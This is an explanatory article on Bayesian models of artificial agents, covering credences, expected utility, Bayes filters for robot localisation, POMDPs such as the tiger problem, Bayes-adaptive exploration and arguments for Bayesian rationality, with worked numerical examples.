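# Bayesian models of artificial agents: how they are used to evaluate, build and describe robots and learning systems

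## The parts of a Bayesian model and its three uses

A Bayesian model of an agent describes mathematically how something that senses and acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot, handles uncertainty or should handle it. The model consists of the probabilities the agent starts with, the probabilities it gives to evidence under each hypothesis, and numbers for how much it values the possible outcomes. Together these determine what the agent should believe after any observation and what it should do next. The framework is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister whose essay on probability was published after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace first worked it out systematically, and in the twentieth century Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave it its modern form by treating probability as a measure of belief. Statisticians, economists and psychologists use it, and engineers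 use it to design robots and learning programs and to explain what those machines do.

### Credences, evidence and utilities

The basic quantity is the credence, or subjective probability: the degree to which an agent believes a hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(H) stands for the agent's credence in hypothesis H. Credences belong to the agent and can differ from the chances out in the world. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), gives the example of a coin with a 0.3 chance of landing heads. Someone who takes the coin for fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and that number is a fact about the person, however badly it fits the coin. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the ordinary laws of probability. A hypothesis that is bound to be true gets 1, and if two hypotheses cannot both be true, then

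P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A racegoer who gives one horse a 0.5 chance of winning and another a 0.2 chance should put the chance that one of the two wins at 0.7.

Credences can also be conditional. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. When P(B) is above zero, it equals P(A and B) / P(B). For a fair die, the probability of a two given an even roll is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

Learning from evidence involves a prior, a likelihood and a posterior. The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Bayes's theorem connects them:

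P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

In the entry *Bayesianism* for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Rescorla applies the theorem to a blood test. A disease affects 2.5% of the population, and the test is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Of 4,000 people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive, but so do 195 of the 3,900 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result therefore has a probability of 95/290, about 0.33, of being ill. The denominator P(E) corresponds to those 290 positives in 4,000. It adds up the probabilities of every way the evidence could have come about, and with many hypotheses it becomes the hardest part of the calculation.

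Bayes' theorem relates credences that an agent holds at a single moment, so it does not by itself require the agent to change them over time. Under a separate rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns E should adopt its old P(H | E) as its new credence in H. The difference matters for machines because a program could store a consistent table of probabilities and never revise it.

Choice requires utilities as well. U(C) is a number for how much the agent wants outcome C, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action. With two possible outcomes, C and D,

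EU(A) = P(C | A) × U(C) + P(D | A) × U(D).

A Bayesian agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a dry picnic has a utility of 10, a wet one −5 and an afternoon at home 2. At a 30% chance of rain, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the agent goes. At 60%, the picnic's expected utility is only 1, so the agent stays home. Engineers often minimise expected cost instead, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed.

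### Evaluation, guidance and description

Rescorla's encyclopedia entry separates three uses of a Bayesian model. The first, *evaluation*, means working out how an ideally rational agent would proceed, as game theorists do when they ask how players should act against one another. The second, *guidance*, means using the model to decide what to do. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used Bayesian methods against the German Enigma code, and searchers used Bayesian analysis to find the wreck of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In engineering, guidance extends to construction, where the designer uses the model to decide how to build or program a system.

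*Description* concerns how a system actually works. For example, low-contrast patterns seem to move more slowly than high-contrast ones. Rescorla recounts that Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion in 2002 with a model in which the visual system combines its evidence with a prior that favours slow speeds. Lower contrast makes the evidence weaker, so the prior has more influence on the perceived speed.

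A Bayesian model can work well for one use and poorly for another. Starting in the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people routinely break Bayesian rules, for instance by letting a random number influence their estimate of the distance between two cities. Many theorists concluded that Bayesian models might be a sound standard for human reasoning but were a poor description of it.

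Researchers in robotics and machine learning tend to combine the three uses. Rescorla remarks in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that they often construct an idealised model to evaluate how an agent should behave, for example in finding its way through an unfamiliar environment. They then use the model to help program a physical system, and afterwards describe the system in the model's terms. This is a sensible way to work, and the description needs no extra work if the program carries out the model's equations. But using the same terms for the model and the system makes it easy to miss when the program does something else.

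### One robot, one set of equations

David Poole and Alan Mackworth use a delivery robot as a running example in their textbook. In *One-Off Decisions* (2023), the robot has to reach the mail room. If it takes the short way, it has a 0.2 probability of slipping and falling down the stairs. The long way is slower, but the probability of an accident is only 0.01. The robot can also wear pads, which add weight but make a fall less damaging. The short way has a utility of 100 without pads and 95 with them if there is no accident, and 3 and 35 if there is one. The long way has a utility of 80 without pads and 75 with them if there is no accident, and 0 and 30 if there is one. The best choice is the short way with pads, which has the highest expected utility, 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83.

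Suppose the robot is now in a building it has never been in, where the floor near the stairs may be slippery, with a prior of 0.5. The risk of an accident on the short way is 0.35 if the floor is slippery and 0.05 if it is not, so the average risk is still 0.2. The robot's camera detects a shine on 80% of slippery floors and 20% of non-slippery ones. After a shine, the posterior for a slippery floor is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk on the short way becomes 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29. If there is no shine, the posterior is 0.2 and the risk is 0.11. The expected utilities are as follows.

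| Action | Before looking | Shine | No shine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 83.0 | 77.6 | 88.4 |
| Short way, no pads | 80.6 | 71.9 | 89.3 |
| Long way, pads | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Looking at the floor once changes the robot's best choice, whether or not it sees a shine. It should go without pads in both cases, taking the long way if it sees a shine and the short way if it doesn't.

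Used as a standard, the table defines what counts as acting well on this information. A robot that sees a shine and still takes the short way with pads has an expected score of 77.6 when it could have had 79.2, so an engineer can call the choice a mistake even if the robot arrives intact.

A programmer who uses the same equations as a blueprint can implement them in different ways. One option is to store the prior, the likelihoods and the utilities in memory and have the processor calculate the posterior and the four expected utilities on every trip. Another is to do the calculations once, in advance, and install a two-line rule: if there is a shine, go the long way without pads; if there is no shine, go the short way without pads. In *Designing Agents*, Poole and Mackworth stress the difference between what the agent knows and what its designer knows. Their example is a car-painting robot,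 which may need a great deal of computation at the design stage and very little on the factory floor.

The equations describe the behaviour of both finished robots equally well. An observer could say that either robot took the long way because it gave a slippery floor a probability of 0.8, but only the robot that computes stores that number. The robots also behave differently once something changes. Suppose the building manager reports that only one such floor in ten is slippery, and an engineer enters the new prior. The computing robot then calculates a posterior of 0.31 after a shine and switches to the short way with pads, now worth 86.5. The other robot's two-line rule doesn't use a prior, so it keeps taking the long way, which is worth 79.2. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether this second robot has credences in some looser sense. Realists think a successful Bayesian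 model describes states the system really has, while instrumentalists think it only fits the behaviour.

A robot in a real building is uncertain about much more than one patch of floor. In *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), the robot can observe its own position exactly, so its belief state, the probability distribution it holds over the possible states of its world, reduces to a distribution over possible maps. In *Follow the Signs*, Cao, Kumar and Curtis (2026) simulated a robot looking for a numbered room in an unfamiliar building, and in their work the standard, the blueprint and the account differ. They define the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent acts without seeing the full state of the world. The states are all the possible floor plans with their signs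 and labels, and the robot loses one point for every step that doesn't reach the goal.

Nobody can enumerate the floor plans or write down the likelihood of every sign, so instead of computing with that model, the program they built has a large language model read the partial map and predict whether the room lies to the right, left, up or down. The program adds 1 to every grid cell on that side, shrinks older scores by a constant factor, and resets explored cells to zero. The grid is not literally a probabilistic belief about where the goal is, though Cao and colleagues describe it as one. It starts at zero everywhere, its scores need not sum to 1, and an unambiguous sign adds no more to a score than a vague hint does.

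The program still does well. Across seven environments, it scored 0.745 on a measure that rewards reaching the goal by a short path. A simpler method that always heads for the nearest unexplored area scored 0.596, although it always found the room and the program sometimes did not. A good score on the task is therefore weak evidence that a robot is doing Bayesian inference.

### What the idealisations leave out

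An idealised model distorts or omits features of the thing it represents. The delivery-robot model, for example, assumes unlimited computation. The calculation is quick with two hypotheses and four actions, but a floor with forty doors, each open or locked, has 2^40 possible states, about 1.1 trillion. The computation needed to solve a POMDP also grows exponentially with the planning horizon, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), which covers team CoSTAR's exploration robots. A finite machine also cannot list a credence for every interval in which a continuous quantity might fall. Rescorla points out that it has to encode these credences indirectly, for example by storing only the mean and variance of a bell curve.

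The model also assumes that its list of hypotheses is complete. The floor is either slippery or not, and nothing else can go wrong. *Prototypical Applications*, another part of Poole and Mackworth's work, mentions children who try to trick the robot and pets that get in its way. The model includes neither, so no evidence could raise their probability. Finally, the model assumes that the designer knows exactly how noisy the camera is, in this case that it registers a shine on 80% of slippery floors.

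How much these assumptions matter depends on the use. Roussos (2021) argues in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* that normative models are idealised representations that people use for normative purposes. On this view, the user's purpose makes a model normative, and the mathematics can stay the same when the purpose changes. An architect's model, for example, first represents a building that does not exist yet, and becomes a standard once a construction team has to build to it. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum holds instead that a model is normative if it is meant to fit normative facts, such as the irrationality of believing a contradiction. Roussos's view seems to fit robots better, because engineers use the same equations as a standard for evaluating a robot, a blueprint for building it and an account of its behaviour, and no fact about rationality changes between these uses.

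Roussos also distinguishes assumptions included because agents ought to satisfy them from those that merely keep the mathematics manageable. Standard Bayesian agents, for example, are certain of every logical truth, but few people would call mathematicians irrational for not knowing whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true before it was proved. A user of the model therefore needs a "key", like the legend on a map, to tell which results to apply to the world and which to ignore.

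The key for the delivery robot differs in each use. In evaluation, 0.8 is the credence that the evidence supports. In building, it is a value for the programmer to make the robot compute or approximate. In description, it is a factual claim about the robot, which may be false. Assuming unlimited computation does little harm when the model is a standard for evaluation, but no programmer can build a robot that has it, and nobody should believe that the finished robot does.

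Varying an idealised assumption slightly can show how far a result depends on it. Roussos gives an example from voting theory. Simulations had suggested that as the electorate grows, majority voting becomes more likely to produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The simulations assumed that every ranking of the options was equally likely. Christian List later proved that under slight but systematic departures from that assumption, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows.

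The same check is easy to run on the delivery robot. In the model, a robot that follows the table has an accident on 6% of trips, because half the time it sees a shine and takes the long way at a risk of 0.01, and half the time it takes the short way at a risk of 0.11. That figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. If the robot is installed where the light is poor and the camera registers a shine on only half of the slippery floors, the program runs as before and the derivation is still valid, but the robot has an accident on about 11% of trips.

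Poole and Mackworth write in *Designing Agents* that a proof that an agent will stay out of bad situations "is only as good as the model." The statistician Richard McElreath, in a 2020 passage reproduced in *Small Worlds and Large Worlds*, writes that performance outside the model "has to be demonstrated rather than logically deduced". Before a claim proved about the model can be applied to the machine, somebody has to show that the program computes what the model prescribes, or comes close enough, and that the real building is close enough to the one in the model. The question for any robot or learning system with a Bayesian description is how much of this anyone has shown, and what people can safely rely on where nobody has.

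## How a robot keeps track of what it cannot see

The delivery robot looked at the floor once and then chose a route, but a robot that drives around a building keeps receiving new sensor readings, and every movement makes the old ones a little less useful. Its program therefore has to keep revising the probabilities. Programs usually do this with the Bayes filter, an algorithm that updates a belief state after each action and sensor reading. The textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2006) bases virtually all its techniques on this filter.

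### State, measurement, control and belief

The *state*, x, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that can affect the future. It includes the robot's pose (its position and heading), the walls and furniture, the people nearby and how fast they are moving, the charge in the battery, and whether each sensor works. A *measurement*, z, is the data the sensors provide at one moment, such as a camera image or a laser scan. A *control*, u, is an action that changes the world, such as driving forward or pushing a door. Doing nothing also counts as a control, because the world can change while the robot waits. Although the odometer, which counts wheel turns, is a sensor, Thrun and colleagues treat its readings as control data because they measure the effect of a control.

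Time runs in steps, numbered t, and in each step the robot first acts and then measures. The robot's belief state, or belief for short, depends on all the measurements and controls so far:

bel(xₜ) = P(xₜ | z₁…zₜ, u₁…uₜ).

A robot's belief is separate from its true state. The true state might be that the robot is at coordinates (14.12, 12.7) and facing 45 degrees. Its belief is a set of numbers in its memory, which may spread probability over many poses or concentrate it on the wrong one. Thrun (2013), in *Particle Filters in Robotics*, mentions a robot soccer competition in which the judges picked up robots at random moments and put them down somewhere else. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem. Just after the move, the robot's belief has not changed, so it still assigns a high probability to a place it has left.

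A state is *complete* if it is the best possible predictor of the future. Knowing earlier states, measurements or controls would not improve a prediction made from a complete state, although the future might still depend on chance. The assumption that the model's state is complete is called the Markov assumption.

Suppose a model of a door has only two states, open and closed, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to a push opening a closed door. If some doors are locked, these two states are not complete, because five failed pushes are a good reason to expect the sixth to fail, and the state "closed" does not record them. Adding a third state, "locked", solves the problem. But Thrun and colleagues point out that nobody can specify a complete state for a realistic robot, because it would have to include the robot's computer memory and the brains of the people around it. Designers pick a small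 set of variables and hope that everything else behaves like random noise.

### Prediction and measurement update

The designer has to supply three probability distributions. The first is the initial belief, bel(x₀), which puts all the probability on one place if the designer knows where the robot starts and spreads it evenly if not. The second is the state transition probability, P(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁), which is the probability of each new state given the previous state and the control. The third is the measurement probability, P(zₜ | xₜ), which is the probability of each sensor reading given the current state.

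The filter then repeats two steps. *Prediction* takes account of the control. For each possible new state, the program adds up all the ways the robot could have got there:

pred(xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) × bel(xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the old states xₜ₋₁. If the state is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The *measurement update* then multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of the new reading:

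bel(xₜ) = η × P(zₜ | xₜ) × pred(xₜ).

The constant η rescales the results so that they sum to 1, as dividing by P(E) does in Bayes' theorem. The new belief starts the next round, so the program can throw away the old readings.

### Opening a door

In the textbook's worked example, a robot faces a door that is either open or closed, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each state. Only the robot can move the door. The robot's camera classifies 60% of open doors and 20% of closed doors as open. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open.

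In the first step the robot does nothing, and the camera reports "open". Doing nothing leaves the door as it was, so the predicted probabilities are still 0.5 and 0.5. The update gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for closed. These sum to 0.4, so η is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the belief becomes 0.75 for open and 0.25 for closed.

In the second step the robot pushes the door, and the camera reports "open" again. The prediction is

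open: 1 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95

closed: 0 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The update gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for open and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for closed. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives beliefs of about 0.983 and 0.017.

Each event's contribution is easier to see in odds. The odds that the door is open start at 1 to 1. An "open" reading is three times as likely from an open door as from a closed one, so it triples the odds to 3 to 1. The push raises them to 19 to 1, and the second reading triples them again to 57 to 1. The push multiplies the odds by more than either reading does. Actions usually make a robot less certain because motors are imprecise, but this push makes the robot more certain because it tends to leave the door open, whether the door was open or closed before.

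Thrun and colleagues warn against treating 0.983 as certainty, and ask the reader to imagine flying on an autopilot with that perceived chance of not crashing. A program that replaced 0.983 with "the door is open" could not calculate whether to drive ahead, because that depends on both the probability and the utilities. If getting through the door is worth 1, driving into a closed door is worth −100, and waiting is worth 0, then driving ahead has an expected utility of about −0.7, so the robot should wait and look again. A third "open" reading would raise the odds to 171 to 1 and the expected utility to about 0.4, so the robot should then drive ahead.

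But the third reading triples the odds only if it is new evidence. If glare on the door made the first two camera readings wrong, it will probably make the third wrong too. The derivation of the filter assumes that errors are not linked in this way.

### Deriving the two steps

The derivation starts from the definition of the belief and applies Bayes' theorem to the latest measurement, with everything earlier as background:

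bel(xₜ) = η × P(zₜ | xₜ, z₁…zₜ₋₁, u₁…uₜ) × P(xₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁, u₁…uₜ).

This step is the first to use the complete-state assumption. If xₜ is complete, earlier measurements and controls don't improve the prediction of the new reading given xₜ, so the first probability simplifies to P(zₜ | xₜ). The second probability is the predicted belief, pred(xₜ). Substituting both gives the measurement update.

The next task is to calculate pred(xₜ). By the law of total probability, it is a sum over all the states the world could have been in one step earlier:

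pred(xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, z₁…zₜ₋₁, u₁…uₜ) × P(xₜ₋₁ | z₁…zₜ₋₁, u₁…uₜ).

The assumption also simplifies the first factor. If xₜ₋₁ is complete, the older data add nothing to it, so the factor becomes P(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁). The control uₜ has to stay because it comes after xₜ₋₁.

The second factor differs from the old belief only in that it also depends on the new control, uₜ. Thrun and colleagues remove uₜ by assuming that the robot chooses its controls at random, so the choice gives no information about the state. This assumption is stricter than necessary, since a control that the program computes from its own past data gives no information beyond those data. The step would fail if a person who could see the door were steering the robot, because a command to push would then be evidence that the door was closed. Without uₜ, the second factor is bel(xₜ₋₁), and the result is the prediction step.

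Each update turns a correct posterior into the correct posterior for the next step, so a filter that starts with the right prior stays correct as long as the assumptions hold. Fox's lecture slides, *Bayesian Filtering*, list these assumptions as a static world, independent noise and a perfect model with no approximation errors. Glare breaks the rule at the first of the two places because it affects the reading but is not part of the state, which contains only "open" and "closed". Earlier readings therefore still carry information about the next one.

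The designer can sometimes repair this by adding the missing variable to the state. An exercise in the textbook adds a variable for whether a distance sensor with a range of 3 metres is faulty, and gives a fault a prior probability of 0.01. A faulty sensor always reports less than 1 metre, while a working one does so a third of the time. One short reading raises the probability of a fault only to about 0.03, but five in a row raise it to 0.71 and ten to 0.998. Designers often leave variables out on purpose because a larger state requires more computation.

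### Three identical doors

The door example has only two states. Robots more often need a filter for localisation, which means working out where they are on a map they already have. The textbook and *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) both use the standard illustration, a robot in a corridor with three doors that look the same. The robot has a map but no information about where in the corridor it is.

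An example with made-up numbers shows how the belief changes. Suppose the corridor is divided into twelve positions, with doors at positions 2, 4 and 8. The robot's door detector responds 80% of the time at a door and 10% of the time at a stretch of wall. When the robot tries to move two positions to the right, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and moves one or three positions with probability 0.1 each, stopping if it reaches the end wall. The robot detects a door, tries to move two positions to the right, and detects a door again.

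| Position | Start | First door reading | After moving | Second door reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (door) | 0.083 | 0.242 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 4 (door) | 0.083 | 0.242 | 0.200 | 0.608 |
| 6 (wall) | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.200 | 0.076 |
| 8 (door) | 0.083 | 0.242 | 0.030 | 0.092 |
| 10 (wall) | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.200 | 0.076 |
| The other seven together | 0.583 | 0.212 | 0.367 | 0.139 |

After the first reading, the belief has three equal peaks, one at each door. A program that kept only one best guess would have to pick one, and would be right about a quarter of the time. The movement shifts the peaks to positions 4, 6 and 10 and lowers them, because the robot may have gone too far or not far enough. Only position 4 has a door, so the second reading raises its probability to 0.61 and lowers the other two.

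The robot had to move to get this result. More readings from the same spot would have made it surer that it was at a door, but the three doors would have remained equally likely. The spacing of the doors also matters. With doors at 2, 4 and 6, the same move would have left two strong candidates. Thrun and colleagues describe a symmetric corridor in which the belief keeps two peaks until the robot enters one of the rooms, however long it drives up and down.

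The stretches of wall also keep some probability after each reading. Each update multiplies the current probability of a position, so a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever the later readings were. If the first detection had been a false alarm, the robot could still be at the door at position 8, and further readings could raise the probability of that position again.

### Between exact models and no models

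Before roboticists programmed robots this way, the main approach, from the mid-1970s, was model-based robotics. It assumed that the planner had a full and accurate model and that the robot would do exactly what the model predicted. Much of the research concerned the hard mathematical problem of planning movements for arms with many joints. According to Thrun and colleagues, applications were limited to places where engineers could remove almost all uncertainty or sense it accurately enough.

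In the mid-1980s, researchers in behaviour-based robotics rejected internal models and used sensor readings to control the robot's actions directly. Rodney Brooks built Genghis, a six-legged robot that walked over rugged ground, controlled by a fairly simple finite-state machine, a program that switches between a small number of fixed modes. The approach later succeeded commercially in a robot vacuum cleaner. It suits tasks in which the robot can choose the right action from its current readings alone. The robot in the corridor can't do this, because it gets the same reading at all three doors and can tell them apart only by using its record of its movements.

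Thrun, who helped develop probabilistic robotics, argues that the behaviour-based school replaced the unrealistic assumption of perfect models with an equally unrealistic assumption of perfect perception. This contrast is a little too simple, since many robots combined the two older methods, with reactive control at the low level and a planner above it. But it does explain what was new about probabilistic robotics, which emerged in the mid-1990s. This approach uses Bayes' theorem to combine a model with sensor readings, on the assumption that neither is good enough alone.

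Rudolf Kalman published the Kalman filter, a version of the Bayes filter for beliefs shaped like a bell curve, in 1960. Versions that use grids or random samples came into robot localisation in the 1990s. In *Probabilistic Robot Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (1995), Simmons and Koenig tracked a robot's location with an explicit probability distribution, and the textbook credits them with naming this use of the Bayes filter "Markov localization". In the same year, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tracked several possible locations at once using "certainty factors", whose update rules did not exactly follow the laws of probability. Fox and colleagues used Markov localisation in Rhino and Minerva, two robots that guided visitors around museums in Bonn and Washington.

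Koenig and Simmons (1998), in *Xavier*, write that their office robot rarely knows exactly where it is but "is never completely lost", because it always has some belief about its pose. A kidnapped robot also has such a belief, but for a while it is badly wrong. A Bayes filter doesn't choose actions, so Koenig and Simmons built Xavier's navigation around a POMDP, which uses the same probabilities to estimate the pose, plan a path and control the robot along it.

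## The ideal agent as a standard for acting in unfamiliar environments

A Bayes filter produces a belief state, and a POMDP adds the information needed to compute the best action from it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by its states, actions and observations, the transition and measurement probabilities that the filter already uses, and a reward r(x, u) for taking action u in state x. The rewards are utilities received step by step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. This has the same effect as ending the run after each step with probability 1 − γ.

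A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Because the robot can't see the state, its policy has to work from the belief state b. The expected immediate reward of action u is

r(b, u) = Σ b(x) × r(x, u),

where the sum runs over all states x. This formula seems to pay an agent for believing that it is in a good place. But Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, point out that the agent cannot gain by deluding itself, because the filter computes the belief from the evidence. That safeguard depends on a correct model of the world.

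The value of a belief state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from it if it acts as well as possible:

V(b) = max over u of [ r(b, u) + γ × Σ P(z | b, u) × V(b′) ].

The sum runs over the possible observations z, and b′ is the belief state that the filter produces after action u and observation z. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. The equation has no bonus for information, so gathering it is worthwhile only if it leads to better actions later. The equation also doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that inform the agent, since most do both. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

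### Listening for the tiger

In their best-known example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and lets it hear the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and a new round begins.

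Hearing the tiger on one side multiplies the odds that it is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so readings on opposite sides cancel out. The belief therefore depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

| Lead of one side over the other | Belief that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
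| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

When to stop listening depends on how much time is left. With one action left, the agent should open a door only if its belief is above 0.9, since below that, listening is better despite losing 1 point. With two actions left, it should listen whatever it believes, because opening a door would reset the game and leave one action with no information to guide it. For a game that continues indefinitely with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. This takes about 2.7 readings on average, so a round is worth about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0.

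Waiting for a lead of three would earn more per round, about 5.2, and would be the right rule if the game ended after one door and later rewards counted in full. In the repeated game, the extra listening delays the next prize, so waiting for a lead of three earns about 0.98 per step, compared with about 1.08 for a lead of two. The best rule also depends on how accurate the listening is and how large the penalty is. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five. When Cassandra and colleagues reduced the penalty for opening the tiger's door, the best policy was to listen once, and eventually not at all.

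An agent can follow the lead-of-two rule using five memory nodes, three for listening and one for opening each door, with arrows that give the next node after each observation. Like the delivery robot with the two-line rule, it meets the standard exactly without storing or calculating probabilities.

### Staying near the coast

Robots face a similar choice when they cross open spaces. Before satellite navigation, ships often stayed near the coast because landmarks helped sailors find their position. Roy and Thrun, in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, applied this idea to the tour-guide robot Minerva, using a map of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. In large areas in the middle of the museum, the walls were out of range of the robot's laser.

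A full POMDP would have been far too large to solve, so Roy and Thrun's planner added a single number to the robot's pose. This was the entropy of its belief,

H = −Σ b(x) × log b(x),

which is zero when the robot is certain and grows as the belief spreads out. The planner charged for distance and gave a larger reward for reaching the goal with low entropy. A conventional planner sent the robot straight across the open floor. The coastal planner sent it towards an obstacle to get a fix on its position and then on to the goal. In a similar example from Thrun and colleagues, the robot goes around an open area about 40 metres wide by staying close to the obstacles.

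The coastal planner produced lower entropy at the goal at every laser range, with the widest gap at short ranges. This is indirect evidence that the robot arrives more often, because a robot can be confident about its position and still be wrong. The planner also assumes that the belief has a single bell-shaped peak, which Roy and Thrun admit is often false for moving robots. The assumption would be false in the corridor with three identical doors. The planner also rewards certainty itself, whereas in a POMDP certainty has value only if it helps the robot earn other rewards.

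### When the rules are unknown

So far the agent has known how its world works and has been uncertain only about the current state. In an unfamiliar environment it may not know what its actions do. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process treats the unknown rules as another hidden part of the state. The agent then plans over *hyper-states*, each of which combines the physical state with the agent's current beliefs about the rules. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version, in which the agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each outcome. With φ as the count, the probability of moving from x to x′ is

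P(x′ | x, u, φ) = φ(x, u, x′) / Σ φ(x, u, x″),

where the sum runs over all possible next states x″. After each step the agent adds 1 to the count for what happened. The initial counts represent the prior.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this assigns a value to exploring. Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two lifts on each trip. The robot knows that lift A comes promptly on 60% of calls. Lift B is new, so the robot starts with a uniform prior over its rate of prompt arrivals, which is equivalent to counting one imaginary prompt arrival and one imaginary delay. A prompt arrival is worth 1, a delay is worth 0, and there is no discounting.

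| Trips left | Lift A every time | Lift B first, then the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With two trips left, lift A has a 0.6 chance of coming promptly and lift B an estimated 0.5 chance. If the robot tries lift B and it comes promptly, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the robot uses it again. Otherwise, the robot goes back to lift A. Trying lift B first gives an expected 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.13 prompt arrivals, fewer than the 1.2 expected from using lift A twice. With four trips left, trying lift B first lowers the expected number of prompt arrivals by 0.1 on the first trip, but the information gained raises it by about 0.13 over the other three. A robot that always chose the lift with the higher current estimate would learn nothing about lift B, because it would never try it.

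*VariBAD* (2019) emphasises that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as it needs to raise its expected reward within the horizon. Such an agent usually earns less than one that already knows the environment, as *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) also notes. If lift B came promptly on 90% of calls, a robot that knew this would average 3.6 prompt arrivals in four trips, while the Bayes-optimal robot would average about 3.4. The Bayes-optimal robot's shortfall is not a mistake, because it had no way of knowing that lift B was better.

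The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that if every state can follow every other, |S|ᵗ hyper-states are reachable after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. With five physical states, there are almost 10 million reachable hyper-states after ten steps.

### The case for the standard

Treating the Bayes-optimal policy as the right one assumes that an agent should have credences that obey the laws of probability, conditionalize on evidence, and maximize expected utility. Philosophers and statisticians have defended and attacked each of these premises.

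Ramsey and de Finetti defended the premise about credences by imagining bets. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.6 that the floor is slippery and also 0.6 that it isn't. It would consider 0.6 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the floor is slippery, and for another that pays 1 if it isn't. If it bought both at that price, it would spend 1.2 and get back 1, a sure loss of 0.2. Critics reply that a delivery robot never places bets, and that being open to a sure loss is not necessarily irrational. A defender can answer that the flaw exists even without the bets, since the robot values the pair of tickets at 1.2 when it could work out that the pair is worth 1.

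A similar argument supports conditionalization. Take the robot whose credence in a slippery floor should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 after it sees a shine, and suppose it plans to move to only 0.6. A trader who knows this can offer it three deals that it considers fair:

- Before looking, the robot pays 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the floor is slippery, with a full refund if there is no shine.
- It also pays 0.1 for a ticket that pays 0.2 if there is a shine, which has a probability of 0.5.
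- If there is a shine, it sells the first ticket back for 0.6.

The robot loses 0.1 whether or not it sees a shine. The argument works only if the robot has a fixed plan for updating and the trader knows that plan in advance. It also assumes that the robot can list everything it might observe before it looks, which is difficult in an unfamiliar environment.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many sensible people break those conditions. For example, people often prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to expect the unknown odds to be worse. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may give extra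 weight to bad outcomes. In the tiger problem, an agent that waits for a lead of two still opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time. A designer who finds this unacceptable can increase the penalty until the agent listens longer, but on Buchak's view changing the utilities cannot capture every reasonable attitude to risk.

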